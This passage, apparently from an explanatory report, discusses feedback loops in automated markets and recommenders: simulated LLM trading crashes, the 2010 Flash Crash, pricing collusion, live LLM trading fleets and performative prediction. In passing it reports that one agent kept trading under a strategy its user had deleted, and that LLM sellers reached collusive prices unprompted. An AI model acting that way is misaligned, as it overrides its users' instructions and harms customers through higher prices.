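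That last number largely determines how far the price falls. If others sell *f* shares a second, the price stops falling at *f*/80 dollars below $100, where the value traders buy shares as fast as the others sell them. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by $2.50. In the simulation it fell by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents holds the same 120,000 shares but sells them within four minutes of deciding to, at up to 500 a second, so the price should fall by up to $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, about 9.6%, probably because orders of 300 shares arrive in clumps and because each share moves this market's price more when the price is volatile.

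### How many agents cause a crash

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall to at least 5% below the stock's value. Without agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. When 100 DeepSeek agents were trading, only 2% of runs ended in a crash, but the share rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents used.

Luna's agents caused these crashes too, although Luna never traded on prices alone. The headline crash therefore happens mainly because many agents sell on the same news at once, and it needs little feedback from the price.

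Two other shocks tested the feedback. Without agents, the market absorbed the first, the ten-minute selling program. DeepSeek agents turned it into a crash in 32% of runs with 200 agents and 94% with 300. It took many more Gemini agents to do the same, and Luna agents had no effect. The second shock was a faster and larger selling program modelled on the 2010 Flash Crash. The price fell by 9.2% without agents, 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents, and 23.7% with 800.

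The fault in all three cases is overreaction rather than oscillation. In a run that Wang and Saxena chart, the agents sold and the value traders brought the price back within minutes. The agents also overreacted to true news. When the stock's value dropped by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price 10 to 11% below the new value.

When DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fall under the large program grew from 17.3% to 35.9%, because the value traders had less time to absorb the sales. Shorter delays made control easier in the loops of earlier sections because those agents were correcting an error, while the DeepSeek agents were adding to one.

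The number of agents needed to cause a crash depends on the simulated market's depth and the timing of the agents' decisions. A market ten times as deep takes about 3,000 agents to crash reliably. When each agent had its own decision interval, between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a headline crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

Some of the trading probabilities are also uncertain, since each is estimated from nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of ten-minute programs that ended in a crash with 800 Gemini agents ranged from 0% to 100%. In a live check, they called Luna separately for every agent's decision after the headline, and the crash rates matched those from the recorded answers. But Luna doesn't respond to prices, so the check provides little evidence about the feedback that DeepSeek's agents create.

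### Which limits stopped the crashes

US exchanges pause trading in a large stock when its price stays at the edge of a band for 15 seconds. In the simulation, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. The fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price and the band moved down with it.

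Wang and Saxena tested three further limits, all in ordinary software outside the LLM:

- a freeze on the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute
- a cap on each agent's holding, and a halt to its trading once it has lost 3%
- a rule that an agent may act on a headline only if a second source confirms it

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

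| Limit | Fake headline | Ten-minute program | Large program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze on orders | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The freeze worked against all three shocks because it responds to the price without waiting for a model to reason. It also caused false alarms. In an hour without a shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

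The effect of a loss limit depended heavily on what happened when an agent reached it. The limit in the table stops the agent from trading. A conventional stop-loss sells the position instead, and with the same 3% threshold it caused the price to fall by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their thresholds, and those agents' sales pushed still more agents past theirs.

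### Selling together without sharing a model

Kohli's simulation covers years instead of an hour, and its agents follow coded rules instead of calling an LLM. Each agent manages one client's portfolio of 20 stocks. It forms a view of each stock, adjusts the portfolio, checks the risk and trades. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when measured volatility exceeds a target, holding half as much at twice the target. Three in ten follow a rule with two thresholds, like a thermostat's. They halve their holdings when the portfolio has lost 15% from its peak, and restore them when that loss has shrunk by half.

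Kohli measures extreme selling by the size of the worst 1% of five-day market falls that the agents cause. The measure was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market. Depending on the agents' market share, it was about 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as with a traditional automated adviser that used the same views but reviewed its clients monthly, on different days.

Extreme selling did not increase when more agents used the same model, even though Kohli estimates that agents built on today's few popular chatbots hold views about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients they serve. When agents share the view that one stock is better than another, they sell the second and buy the first, which leaves the market as a whole roughly where it was, whereas the risk rules make them sell everything at once.

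| Change | Effect on extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular models instead of one dominant one | no measurable change |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
| Different risk-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| A breaker that caps the agents' daily trading when the total is high | −35% |
| The last three combined | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. It also reduced the share of days on which the breaker was active from 14.6% to 0.7%.

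The best way to reduce extreme selling depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut extreme selling by 65% and slower trading cut it by 19%. When every agent used the loss rule, slower trading cut extreme selling by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

Kohli also replayed real stock returns with agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 low 1.5 points shallower, because in 2008 they sold early and were buying again before the market reached its low.

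### The assumptions behind the 63%

Kohli's model uses stock returns from 1990 to 2022 and published measurements of the chatbots' market shares and the correlation between language models. Data on trading by such agents barely exist yet, so the model uses a hypothetical figure for their share of the market and assumes how many of them use each risk rule. The 63% figure is therefore a result about these rules in this simulated market and is not a forecast.

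Kohli changed 14 assumptions in the model, including how strongly trades move prices and how many agents use the risk rules, and the reduction stayed between 59% and 70%.

The finding about shared models depends more on how the agents form their views. Normally, a view shifts a client's portfolio only slightly, mostly from one stock to another. But sharing a model had a large effect when Kohli gave the agents a false pessimistic view for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when the error was in a dominant model used by 80% of agents, and by 0.19% when it was in one of ten equally popular models.

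The LLMs that Wang and Saxena tested behaved more like the second case, selling a whole holding because of one headline. Mixing all three models didn't prevent this, and the market still crashed in 92% of runs with 200 agents. Diversity helps only if the models make different decisions. The mixture reduced the fall during the large selling program from 17.3% to 12.8% because Luna's agents didn't join in the selling.

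Kohli also assumes that price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. This prevents price falls and the selling they trigger from amplifying each other without limit. When impact was instead proportional to the amount sold and every agent used the risk rules, the measure of extreme selling rose from 3.1% to 10.5% as the agents' share of the market grew from 5% to 20%. The model does not include traders who anticipate the agents' sales, and such traders could make price falls smaller or larger.

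### Trend followers and vanishing market makers

In both simulations, the instability would be hard to see in ordinary statistics. Kohli's agents barely changed the market's yearly volatility, even when they managed 15% of it. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves a stronger result for a simple market in which the price change *r* follows

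*r*(*t*) = *β*·*D*(*t*−1) + news

Here *D* is 1 if the last change was a rise and −1 if it was a fall. The coefficient *β* is positive when trend followers dominate and negative when traders who bet against the last move dominate. Two markets with coefficients *β* and −*β* have the same volatility, but if *β* equals the standard deviation of the news, a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average in the market with *β* and 1.2 in the market with −*β*. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to look at whether successive changes go in the same direction.

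Aldridge calls the second market stabilising because its falls are short. But by the same equation, its price reverses direction in 84% of periods, so it isn't steady in the sense used here.

In this model, a trader who pays a fee to trade never profits from betting against trend followers. Such a trader can profit, if at all, only by buying or selling alongside them and closing the position a period later. Market makers, who earn a fee for trading with others, do take the other side. But Aldridge's worked example shows hysteresis that nobody designed, because the market makers all leave when the capital following the trend rises to 0.51 and come back only when it falls below 0.21.

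In that example, the average run of falls lengthens only modestly, from 3.0 to 3.4 periods. Aldridge also reports no overall tendency for price moves to continue or reverse in two years of hourly data for three cryptocurrencies, so the theory still lacks support from real markets.

Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend followers. Aldridge's traders don't need to coordinate, because joining the trend becomes more profitable as others join.

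LLMs may also bring instability from their training data. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) reports that LLM traders in a simulated market adopted human investors' habits, which contributed to the market's instability, and recommends safeguards in the prompt. Wang and Saxena's results suggest that prompts alone are unreliable. Giving DeepSeek agents five different investor personalities cut headline crashes from 92% of runs to 4% with 200 agents, but every run with 400 agents still crashed. With Luna, one of the personalities sold when prices fell. As a result, every ten-minute selling program caused a crash with 400 agents, while none had without the personalities.

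### Sellers that undercut and reset

Learning agents can also produce a lasting oscillation in prices. The classic example is Timo Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), in which two simulated sellers take turns setting a price. Each uses Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits and updates it after each result. Here the table has one estimate for each combination of a price the seller could charge and a price its rival might be charging.

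The invented example below shows the kind of cycle that can result. Twelve customers each buy one item per turn from the cheaper seller, and the items cost nothing to make.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller A's price | **6** | 6 | **4** | 4 | **2** | 2 | **6** |
| Seller B's price | 1 | **5** | 5 | **3** | 3 | **1** | 1 |
| Customers pay | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

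The seller whose turn it is (in bold) undercuts its rival by 1. When B's price reaches 1, A goes back to 6, losing its customers for two turns, and B responds by raising its price to 5. Over six turns A earns 72. It would have earned only 36 by matching B's price and splitting the customers. B earns 120, so each seller would rather the other raised its price first.

Nothing outside the loop changes in this example, so the cycle is a limit cycle. When Klein's sellers had few prices to choose from, they often settled on one constant high price. As the number of available prices grew, they were more likely to end up in cycles, with average prices still above the competitive level.

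Later work has concentrated on how high prices are rather than on whether they cycle. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that agents that learned only from the prices they had charged could reach nearly monopoly prices. Agents that also calculated what other prices would have earned learned to compete, provided they ignored future profits. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that LLM sellers quickly arrived at high prices without instructions to collude, and that seemingly harmless changes to the prompt affected how high those prices were. A study of whether prices are steady would need the whole sequence of prices, because cycles don't show up in an average.

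### The Bank of England's warnings

The Bank of England's warnings about trading agents are judgements about what could happen, not measurements, and they have become more pointed within about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as a possible future risk.

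The Bank of England was running simulations and scenario exercises on AI by April 2026, with herding as one focus, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In her June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), deputy governor Sarah Breeden warned that agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they responded similarly to the same triggers. She also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches for faulty AI models.

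Hall spoke again in November, in a talk titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall saw a danger of collusion, greater volatility and less reliable liquidity, so traders might struggle to find someone to trade with. The same month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

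Breeden also said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, although this could change quickly. The Bank is running experiments with the Bundesbank and the innovation hub of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design could cause herding.

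## Trading and pricing algorithms in real markets

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points (CNNMoney, 2010). A joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a feedback loop between one selling program and other traders.

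### A selling program paced by volume

A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to offset the risk of shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the regulators' report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), its selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

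The program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. Suppose each contract it sells leads to *m* contracts of trading, including its own sale and any resales. The program then sells another 0.09*m* contracts. If buyers keep what they buy, *m* is 1 and the effect soon dies out. If *m* is above about 11 because traders keep passing the contracts on, the program's own sales are enough to make it sell faster and faster.

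High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds or less, were among the first buyers. The timeline below uses the report's figures, some as quoted in the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| Before 2:41 | Fast traders build up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts |
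| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts, and the E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier price |

In the 15 seconds before the pause, trading volume rose while the market's capacity to absorb sales fell. Under the 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of trading would raise the program's sales over the next minute by about 2,400, although the fast traders had bought only 200 more contracts than they sold. The remaining buy orders were less than 1% of that morning's level. A program that set its pace by the volume of waiting buy orders would have slowed down.

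The exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because it detected that a cascade of automatic sell orders could push the price too far. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders during the pause. If volume had been steady, the pause would have cut a one-minute volume count by only a twelfth, so it probably helped mainly by giving buyers time to return, not by slowing the program. The price recovered even though the program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell at that point.

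This timing strongly suggests that the pause stopped the feedback loop, but a single event can't show what would have happened without it. The pause covered only the E-mini, and some individual shares kept falling afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of that day's volume. Reuters named the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm neither confirmed nor denied this, but said it was one of about 250 firms trading while the market fell.

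The sell order's small share of trading volume is weak evidence that it was harmless, because volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. A more informative comparison is with the number of contracts that short-term traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues analysed the E-mini transactions of more than 15,000 accounts over four days. The fast traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the planned sale.

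The same data are also evidence against a malfunction in the fast traders' programs. The fast traders' holdings responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it, while the market makers' response changed. A policy that causes no trouble in ordinary trading can therefore take part in a crash when the disturbance is large enough. Kirilenko and colleagues don't claim that these responses caused the fall, since prices and holdings affect each other.

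Other accounts emphasise different parts of the market, and more than one explanation could be correct. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Menkveld and Yueshen, who argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex argues that the selling program only placed orders that waited for a buyer, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were to sell immediately. In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash with large orders he intended to cancel.

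### Quotes that undercut and reset

The Flash Crash was one fall and one recovery, apart from the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. Repeated swings are easier to find in quotes, the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. *High Frequency Quoting* (Hasbrouck, 2012) describes a day in April 2011 when the best price offered for shares in AEP Industries, a packaging company, was mostly steady but sometimes changed extremely fast. The average price was about the same before, during and after these episodes, and trading did not increase, so new information about the company is an unlikely cause.

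Hasbrouck measured such swings across 150 companies by comparing the variance of quotes over different periods. If prices followed a random walk, variance would grow in proportion to time. A quote that keeps moving away and back has more short-term variance than a random walk with the same long-term variance. At 50 milliseconds, the variance was on average about three times the random-walk figure, but only 1.3 times for the most heavily traded fifth of companies.

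The likely explanation is an Edgeworth cycle, the pattern of undercutting and resetting that Klein's simulated sellers produced. Skewness measures how lopsided the price changes in such a cycle are. If the price falls in *n* steps of one unit each and then returns in a single jump, the skewness is (*n* − 1)/√*n*. This is zero when the price alternates between two values and 1.5 when it takes four steps down before each jump.

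Hasbrouck found that skewness was about 50% larger when quotes were unusually volatile. Quotes were also more volatile when exchanges competed more, so manipulation by a single trader is less likely to be the main cause. But the data identify exchanges, not traders, so they can't show whose program responded to whose. The 2014 version describes the skewness of buying and selling prices with the opposite signs from those its theory predicts, which may be a mistake. The published version, *High-Frequency Quoting* (2018), still favours cycles of undercutting over random price-setting.

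The rules behind such cycles are easier to identify on Amazon. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing Facilitates Tacit Collusion* (2022) uses data on sellers who use repricing software. Rules that undercut competitors drive prices down, so some sellers deliberately create a cycle by adding a rule that regularly resets their price to a higher level. The reset can lead rivals' software to raise its prices too, after which the undercutting starts again.

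### How a book came to cost $23.7 million

Two pricing rules can also make prices grow without oscillation. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were asking millions of dollars for new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a textbook on developmental biology. In his blog post *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, he worked out their rules from several days of prices. Once a day, the first seller set its price to 0.9983 times the second's, and the second then set its price to 1.270589 times the first's new price.

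The two multipliers combine to 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684, so both prices rose by nearly 27% a day. The table starts on the day Eisen first saw the prices, and later values are calculated from the rules.

| Day | Cheaper copy ($ million) | Dearer copy ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.19 | 2.79 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 18.65 | 23.70 |

At this rate, a price of $100 would take about 52 days to reach $23.7 million. Each seller's rule looked sensible on its own. The cheaper seller slightly undercut its rival, and Eisen guessed that the more expensive seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in. Together, the rules formed a loop with a root λ of 1.2684, the product of the two sellers' price multipliers. A positive root above 1 makes a quantity grow without reversing. If the product had been below 1, the prices would have fallen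 every day.

The rise ended when the cheaper seller cut its price to about $106. The other seller's price then fell to about $135, still 1.27 times as high. An upper price limit in either program would have stopped the rise much earlier.

People wrote most of the rules in these cases, including the 9% sales target and the multipliers, so the cases don't show how often a learned agent would make the same mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to learned agents, but their multipliers would be harder to find than the fixed ones Eisen recovered from a few days of prices.

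### Thousands of language models trading for their users

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest public record of LLM agents placing live orders. It covers two fleets built by the same laboratory. In DX Terminal Pro, users put real money into 3,505 accounts that traded 12 memecoins, cryptocurrencies with little purpose beyond speculation, for 21 days. A Qwen3 model decided about every five minutes whether each account should buy, sell or wait. In DXAP, users created agents to trade cryptocurrency derivatives from June to August 2026. Most of these agents used pretend money at live prices, though the record includes 5,035 real-money trades.

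Most of the second fleet makes simulated trades, which can't move prices, so the part of the feedback loop that runs through prices is open. The agents still see the results of their earlier trades in their accounts. In the first fleet, many copies of one model traded real money in small markets, where feedback through prices was possible. On 1 March, 1,544 of 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. On 3,878 occasions, at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. However, 93% of trades fell in five-minute periods with both buying and selling, and Barton and colleagues don't estimate how far the agents themselves moved prices.

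The first fleet made about 300,000 blockchain transactions in 7.5 million calls, so its agents waited on about 96% of calls. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it at the same price lost about 4.5%. The median account lost about half its value.

Barton and colleagues measured run-to-run variance with a replay test, in which models faced recorded market situations and had to pick a trade. Over three repeats of the same situation, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases and two Qwen3.7 models changed theirs in 90 to 95%. The changes had no measurable cost. These figures probably overstate how much live trades would differ, because the models could not choose to wait and had to pick a trade even when they had no real preference. Barton and colleagues don't report how often an agent reversed its own position, which would be the most direct measure of flip-flopping.

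One agent also persisted with a strategy that its user had deleted, opening 31 of 32 positions under it and still citing it three weeks later. More frequent writing to an agent's memory was also correlated with lower profits, though this doesn't show that the memory caused them.

### Overtrading, fees and bad forecasts

An agent that trades often and loses money may have poor forecasts, high fees or both. Let *g* be its average gain per completed trade before fees, *c* the fees for buying and selling, and *N* the number of trades. Its total result is

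*N*·(*g* − *c*)

If *g* is negative, the trades lose money even without fees. If *g* is positive but smaller than *c*, the agent is right on average but acts on price changes too small to pay for the trade. This is the clearest form of overtrading, and a deadband would help. An agent with no forecasting ability has a *g* near zero, so every extra trade costs it about *c*.

The second fleet had a negative *g*. From 8 June to 26 July, it lost $217,000 with a 0.055% fee on each purchase and sale. Without fees, it would have lost $148,000, about a third less. The simulated accounts left out some other costs, so a fleet trading real money would probably have lost more.

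The agents also didn't change positions unusually fast. In a four-day comparison, they held a position for a median of 2.05 hours, against 2.18 hours for small traders on the same exchange. But only 41% of their trades made money, compared with 50% for the small traders. The agents opened positions after a price had risen by more than 0.75% in an hour about 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. On average, prices didn't keep rising over the next four hours, so the agents were overreacting to information that had no forecasting value.

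The size of the agents' positions made matters worse. Agents could use leverage, which multiplies the profits and losses on the money they put in. Median leverage was 5 in both the calmest and the most volatile markets, although prices varied 5.7 times as much in the most volatile. In control terms, the agents kept the same gain however noisy the signal was. The exchange forcibly closed positions when losses had used up the money behind them, which happened to 0.7% of positions in the calmest markets and 4.3% in the most volatile.

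### Settings against instructions

Users could set an agent's risk and trading frequency on a scale of 1 to 5 and write instructions in plain English. The risk setting strongly predicted leverage. When the frequency setting and the instructions conflicted, the result depended on the software. In the first fleet, agents at the lowest frequency setting traded in 1.5% of calls, or in 4.0% if users insisted on more trading in their instructions. In the second fleet, instructions routinely overrode the setting.

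One prompt asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed their position. Agents that stated this distance took positions of the same size as those that didn't, but the exchange closed 5.8% of their positions, compared with 1.2% for the others. The calculation didn't restrain these agents, but it may not have caused the difference, because they were probably more aggressive to begin with.

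Barton and colleagues applied a fixed exit rule to the recorded positions, closing each one after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points, and about 60% of the improvement came from avoiding the largest losses. But none of the 16 exit rules they tested made the fleet profitable, because an exit rule doesn't improve the choice of what to buy.

### Alpha Arena

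Alpha Arena, a contest that the startup Nof1 ran in October and November 2025, gave six LLMs $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives. Every two to three minutes, the software sent all six models the same instructions and data. Their orders were tiny compared with the bitcoin market, so the important feedback came through each agent's own account rather than the price.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* (2025) describes overtrading in test runs before the contest. The agents took quick, tiny gains that fees erased, which matches a positive *g* smaller than *c*. In response, Nof1 changed the prompt to require agents to state a profit target, a maximum loss and the conditions that would invalidate their plan. The new prompt also encouraged fewer, larger trades, allowed leverage, and tied trade size to the model's confidence. Nof1 made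 these changes together and doesn't report the effect of each one.

The exit plan works like a thermostat with two thresholds, because the agent keeps its position while the price stays between two exit prices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000, with exits at $106,361 and $111,000. It kept the position through 443 calls over almost 16 hours, until the price reached the upper exit. At a fee of 0.055% per order, buying and selling this position on alternate calls would have cost about $16,000 in total, more than the roughly $10,300 in the account when the trade began.

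The two thresholds didn't guarantee steady behavior, because the model could still close a position early. Gemini 2.5 Pro overrode its exit plans more often than the other models and traded the most. Some agents had trouble following their own plans. GPT-5, for example, later questioned what one of its exit conditions meant.

Small changes to the prompt could also alter the direction of an agent's response. Early prompts listed prices from newest to oldest and said so, but several models read them in the opposite order, which makes a falling price look like a rising one. Listing the oldest price first fixed the problem. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *When Agents Trade* that the design of the agent around a model affected results more than the choice of model. Their agents made one decision a day with simulated money.

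Only two models made a profit in the first season of Alpha Arena. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max ended with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126, a loss of 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%. Final balances depend on fees, forecasts, leverage and luck, so they don't show whether the new prompt had stopped the overtrading. Later contests included newer models, but ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that most still lost money, traded too much and made very different decisions when given identical instructions.

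### Finding a cause in a trading record

Chance alone can produce large differences between trading agents. In the second fleet, groups with identical instructions ended about $3,500 apart. Moving an agent's schedule by 15 minutes could turn an $88 loss into a $21 gain. Barton and colleagues therefore treat any difference smaller than the one between identical groups as noise. They also count market days instead of trades when they calculate uncertainty, because all trades on one day share the same price movements.

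Trading records can sometimes reveal a cause if the software has a sharp cut-off. The second fleet's prompts listed the three coins that had risen most. Agents chose the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two had behaved almost identically, probably because only the third was listed. The evidence on trading frequency is weaker. Agents that followed price trends at the highest frequency setting held about 11% of positions but accounted for 62% of forced closures. Users had chosen both the strategy and the setting, so the setting may not have been responsible. The laboratory would have to assign settings at random to find out.

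A backtest runs an agent on past prices, so it can be repeated under the same conditions, unlike trading in a live market. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times on US stocks. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart on the 2026 data. A single season of a contest is therefore poor evidence of skill, especially with leverage. A prompt rule had a much clearer effect. Telling GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets cut its share in stocks by 30.3 points, and the share fell in all six pairs of runs.

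A backtest is open-loop, so it can't show whether an agent's orders would make a market swing. One could have tested this in Barton and colleagues' first fleet by stopping a random group of agents at random times and comparing price movements then with those at other times, much as an engineer switches a controller to manual.

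## Recommendation, advertising and route guidance

Recommendation, advertising and navigation systems act mostly on people, whose reactions become the data the systems use next. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

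### When retraining settles and when it swings

Suppose an app forecasts how many more guests than usual a restaurant will have each evening. Without the app, there would be μ extra guests. Each extra guest in the forecast changes the number who actually come by ε. If the app uses tonight's attendance as tomorrow's forecast, then

θ(*t*+1) = μ + ε·θ(*t*)

where θ(*t*) is the forecast for evening *t*. If people like a crowd, ε is positive, and if they avoid one, it is negative. The table uses an invented μ of 10 and a first forecast of 10, based on data from before the app existed.

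| Evening | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, ε = 0.8 | 10 | 18.0 | 24.4 | 29.5 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 39.5 |
| Forecast, ε = −0.8 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 6.7 |
| Forecast, ε = −1.2 | 10 | −2.0 | 12.4 | −4.9 | 15.9 | −9.0 | 20.8 |

With ε at 0.8, the forecast rises gradually to 50 extra guests, five times as many as there would be without the app, without reversing. At −0.8, it alternates above and below 5.6 before settling there. At −1.2, the swings grow until something outside the equation, such as the number of tables, limits them.

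The resting point is μ/(1 − ε), and each update multiplies the distance from it by ε. In the one-line model without delay, this corresponds to a gain of 1 − ε, so an ε of −1.2 gives a gain of 2.2, just above the limit of 2.

An app that moves its forecast only a fraction *a* of the way towards the new data multiplies the distance by 1 − *a*(1 − ε) instead. Smaller updates can therefore stop an oscillation. With ε at −1.2 and *a* at one half, for example, the factor is −0.1 and the swings vanish almost at once. If ε is above 1, the factor exceeds 1 for every *a*, so smaller updates only slow the growth.

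Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for models with many parameters. Retraining converges to a single resting point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, ignoring direction. The loss is the error measure that training minimises. Its curvature is at least γ, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. For squared error, as in the restaurant example, γ equals β, so the forecast settles if its signed ε lies between −1 and 1.

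The proof also requires people's responses to change gradually as the forecast changes. If the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

To test retraining, Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank using the real credit records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants followed a formula to change three features, such as their number of open credit lines, and so lower the risk that the bank's model assigned to them. These changes did not affect whether they would repay. The model settled within a few rounds when applicants could change their features only a little, but did not settle when they could change them a lot. In a version with only two features, it oscillated.

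*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining converges more easily if part of the data doesn't react to the model. If half of the restaurant's guests never looked at the app, an ε of −1.2 would become −0.6, and the swings would die out.

### Recommenders that narrow what people see

Research on recommenders mostly describes drift in one direction, as in the first row of the table. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) simulates one user and a system that shows five items at a time. Clicking on an item raises the user's interest in it by a small amount δ, which differs between items, and ignoring the item lowers that interest by δ. When the user's interest in an item is 1, they click on it about 73% of the time, so showing it raises their interest by 0.46δ on average, which makes the next click more likely.

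With four of the five recommendation methods tested, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The fifth method chose items at random, and even then interests slowly became extreme.

More accurate predictions sped up the narrowing. Adding some random recommendations usually slows it, but it can also help the system find the most reinforcing items sooner. The remedy that follows from the theory is to limit how often a user sees any one item, which requires a steady supply of new ones.

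The simulation also included items with a negative δ, where a click lowers interest, as when a listener tires of a song. The paper states that interest in every item becomes extreme, but under its update rule, interest in these items drifts back towards zero. This response to clicks could in principle cause swings, but each step in the simulation was at most 0.01, too small to overshoot by much.

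Evidence from real services is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which recommendations became less diverse over time, and a Facebook study in which users' own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) cites evidence that Twitter's recommender helped to form polarised groups around vaccine scepticism during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also predicts that recommenders that generate content could worsen such problems or help counter them.

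### Creators who respond to the ranking

Creators have a reason to work against a ranking, because the best topic for one creator depends on what the others offer. In the example below, two creators each choose a topic, and the system shows each viewer the video that suits them better. The numbers, from 0 to 1, measure how well each topic suits each viewer.

| Topic | Viewer 1 | Viewer 2 | Viewer 3 |
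|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Music | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

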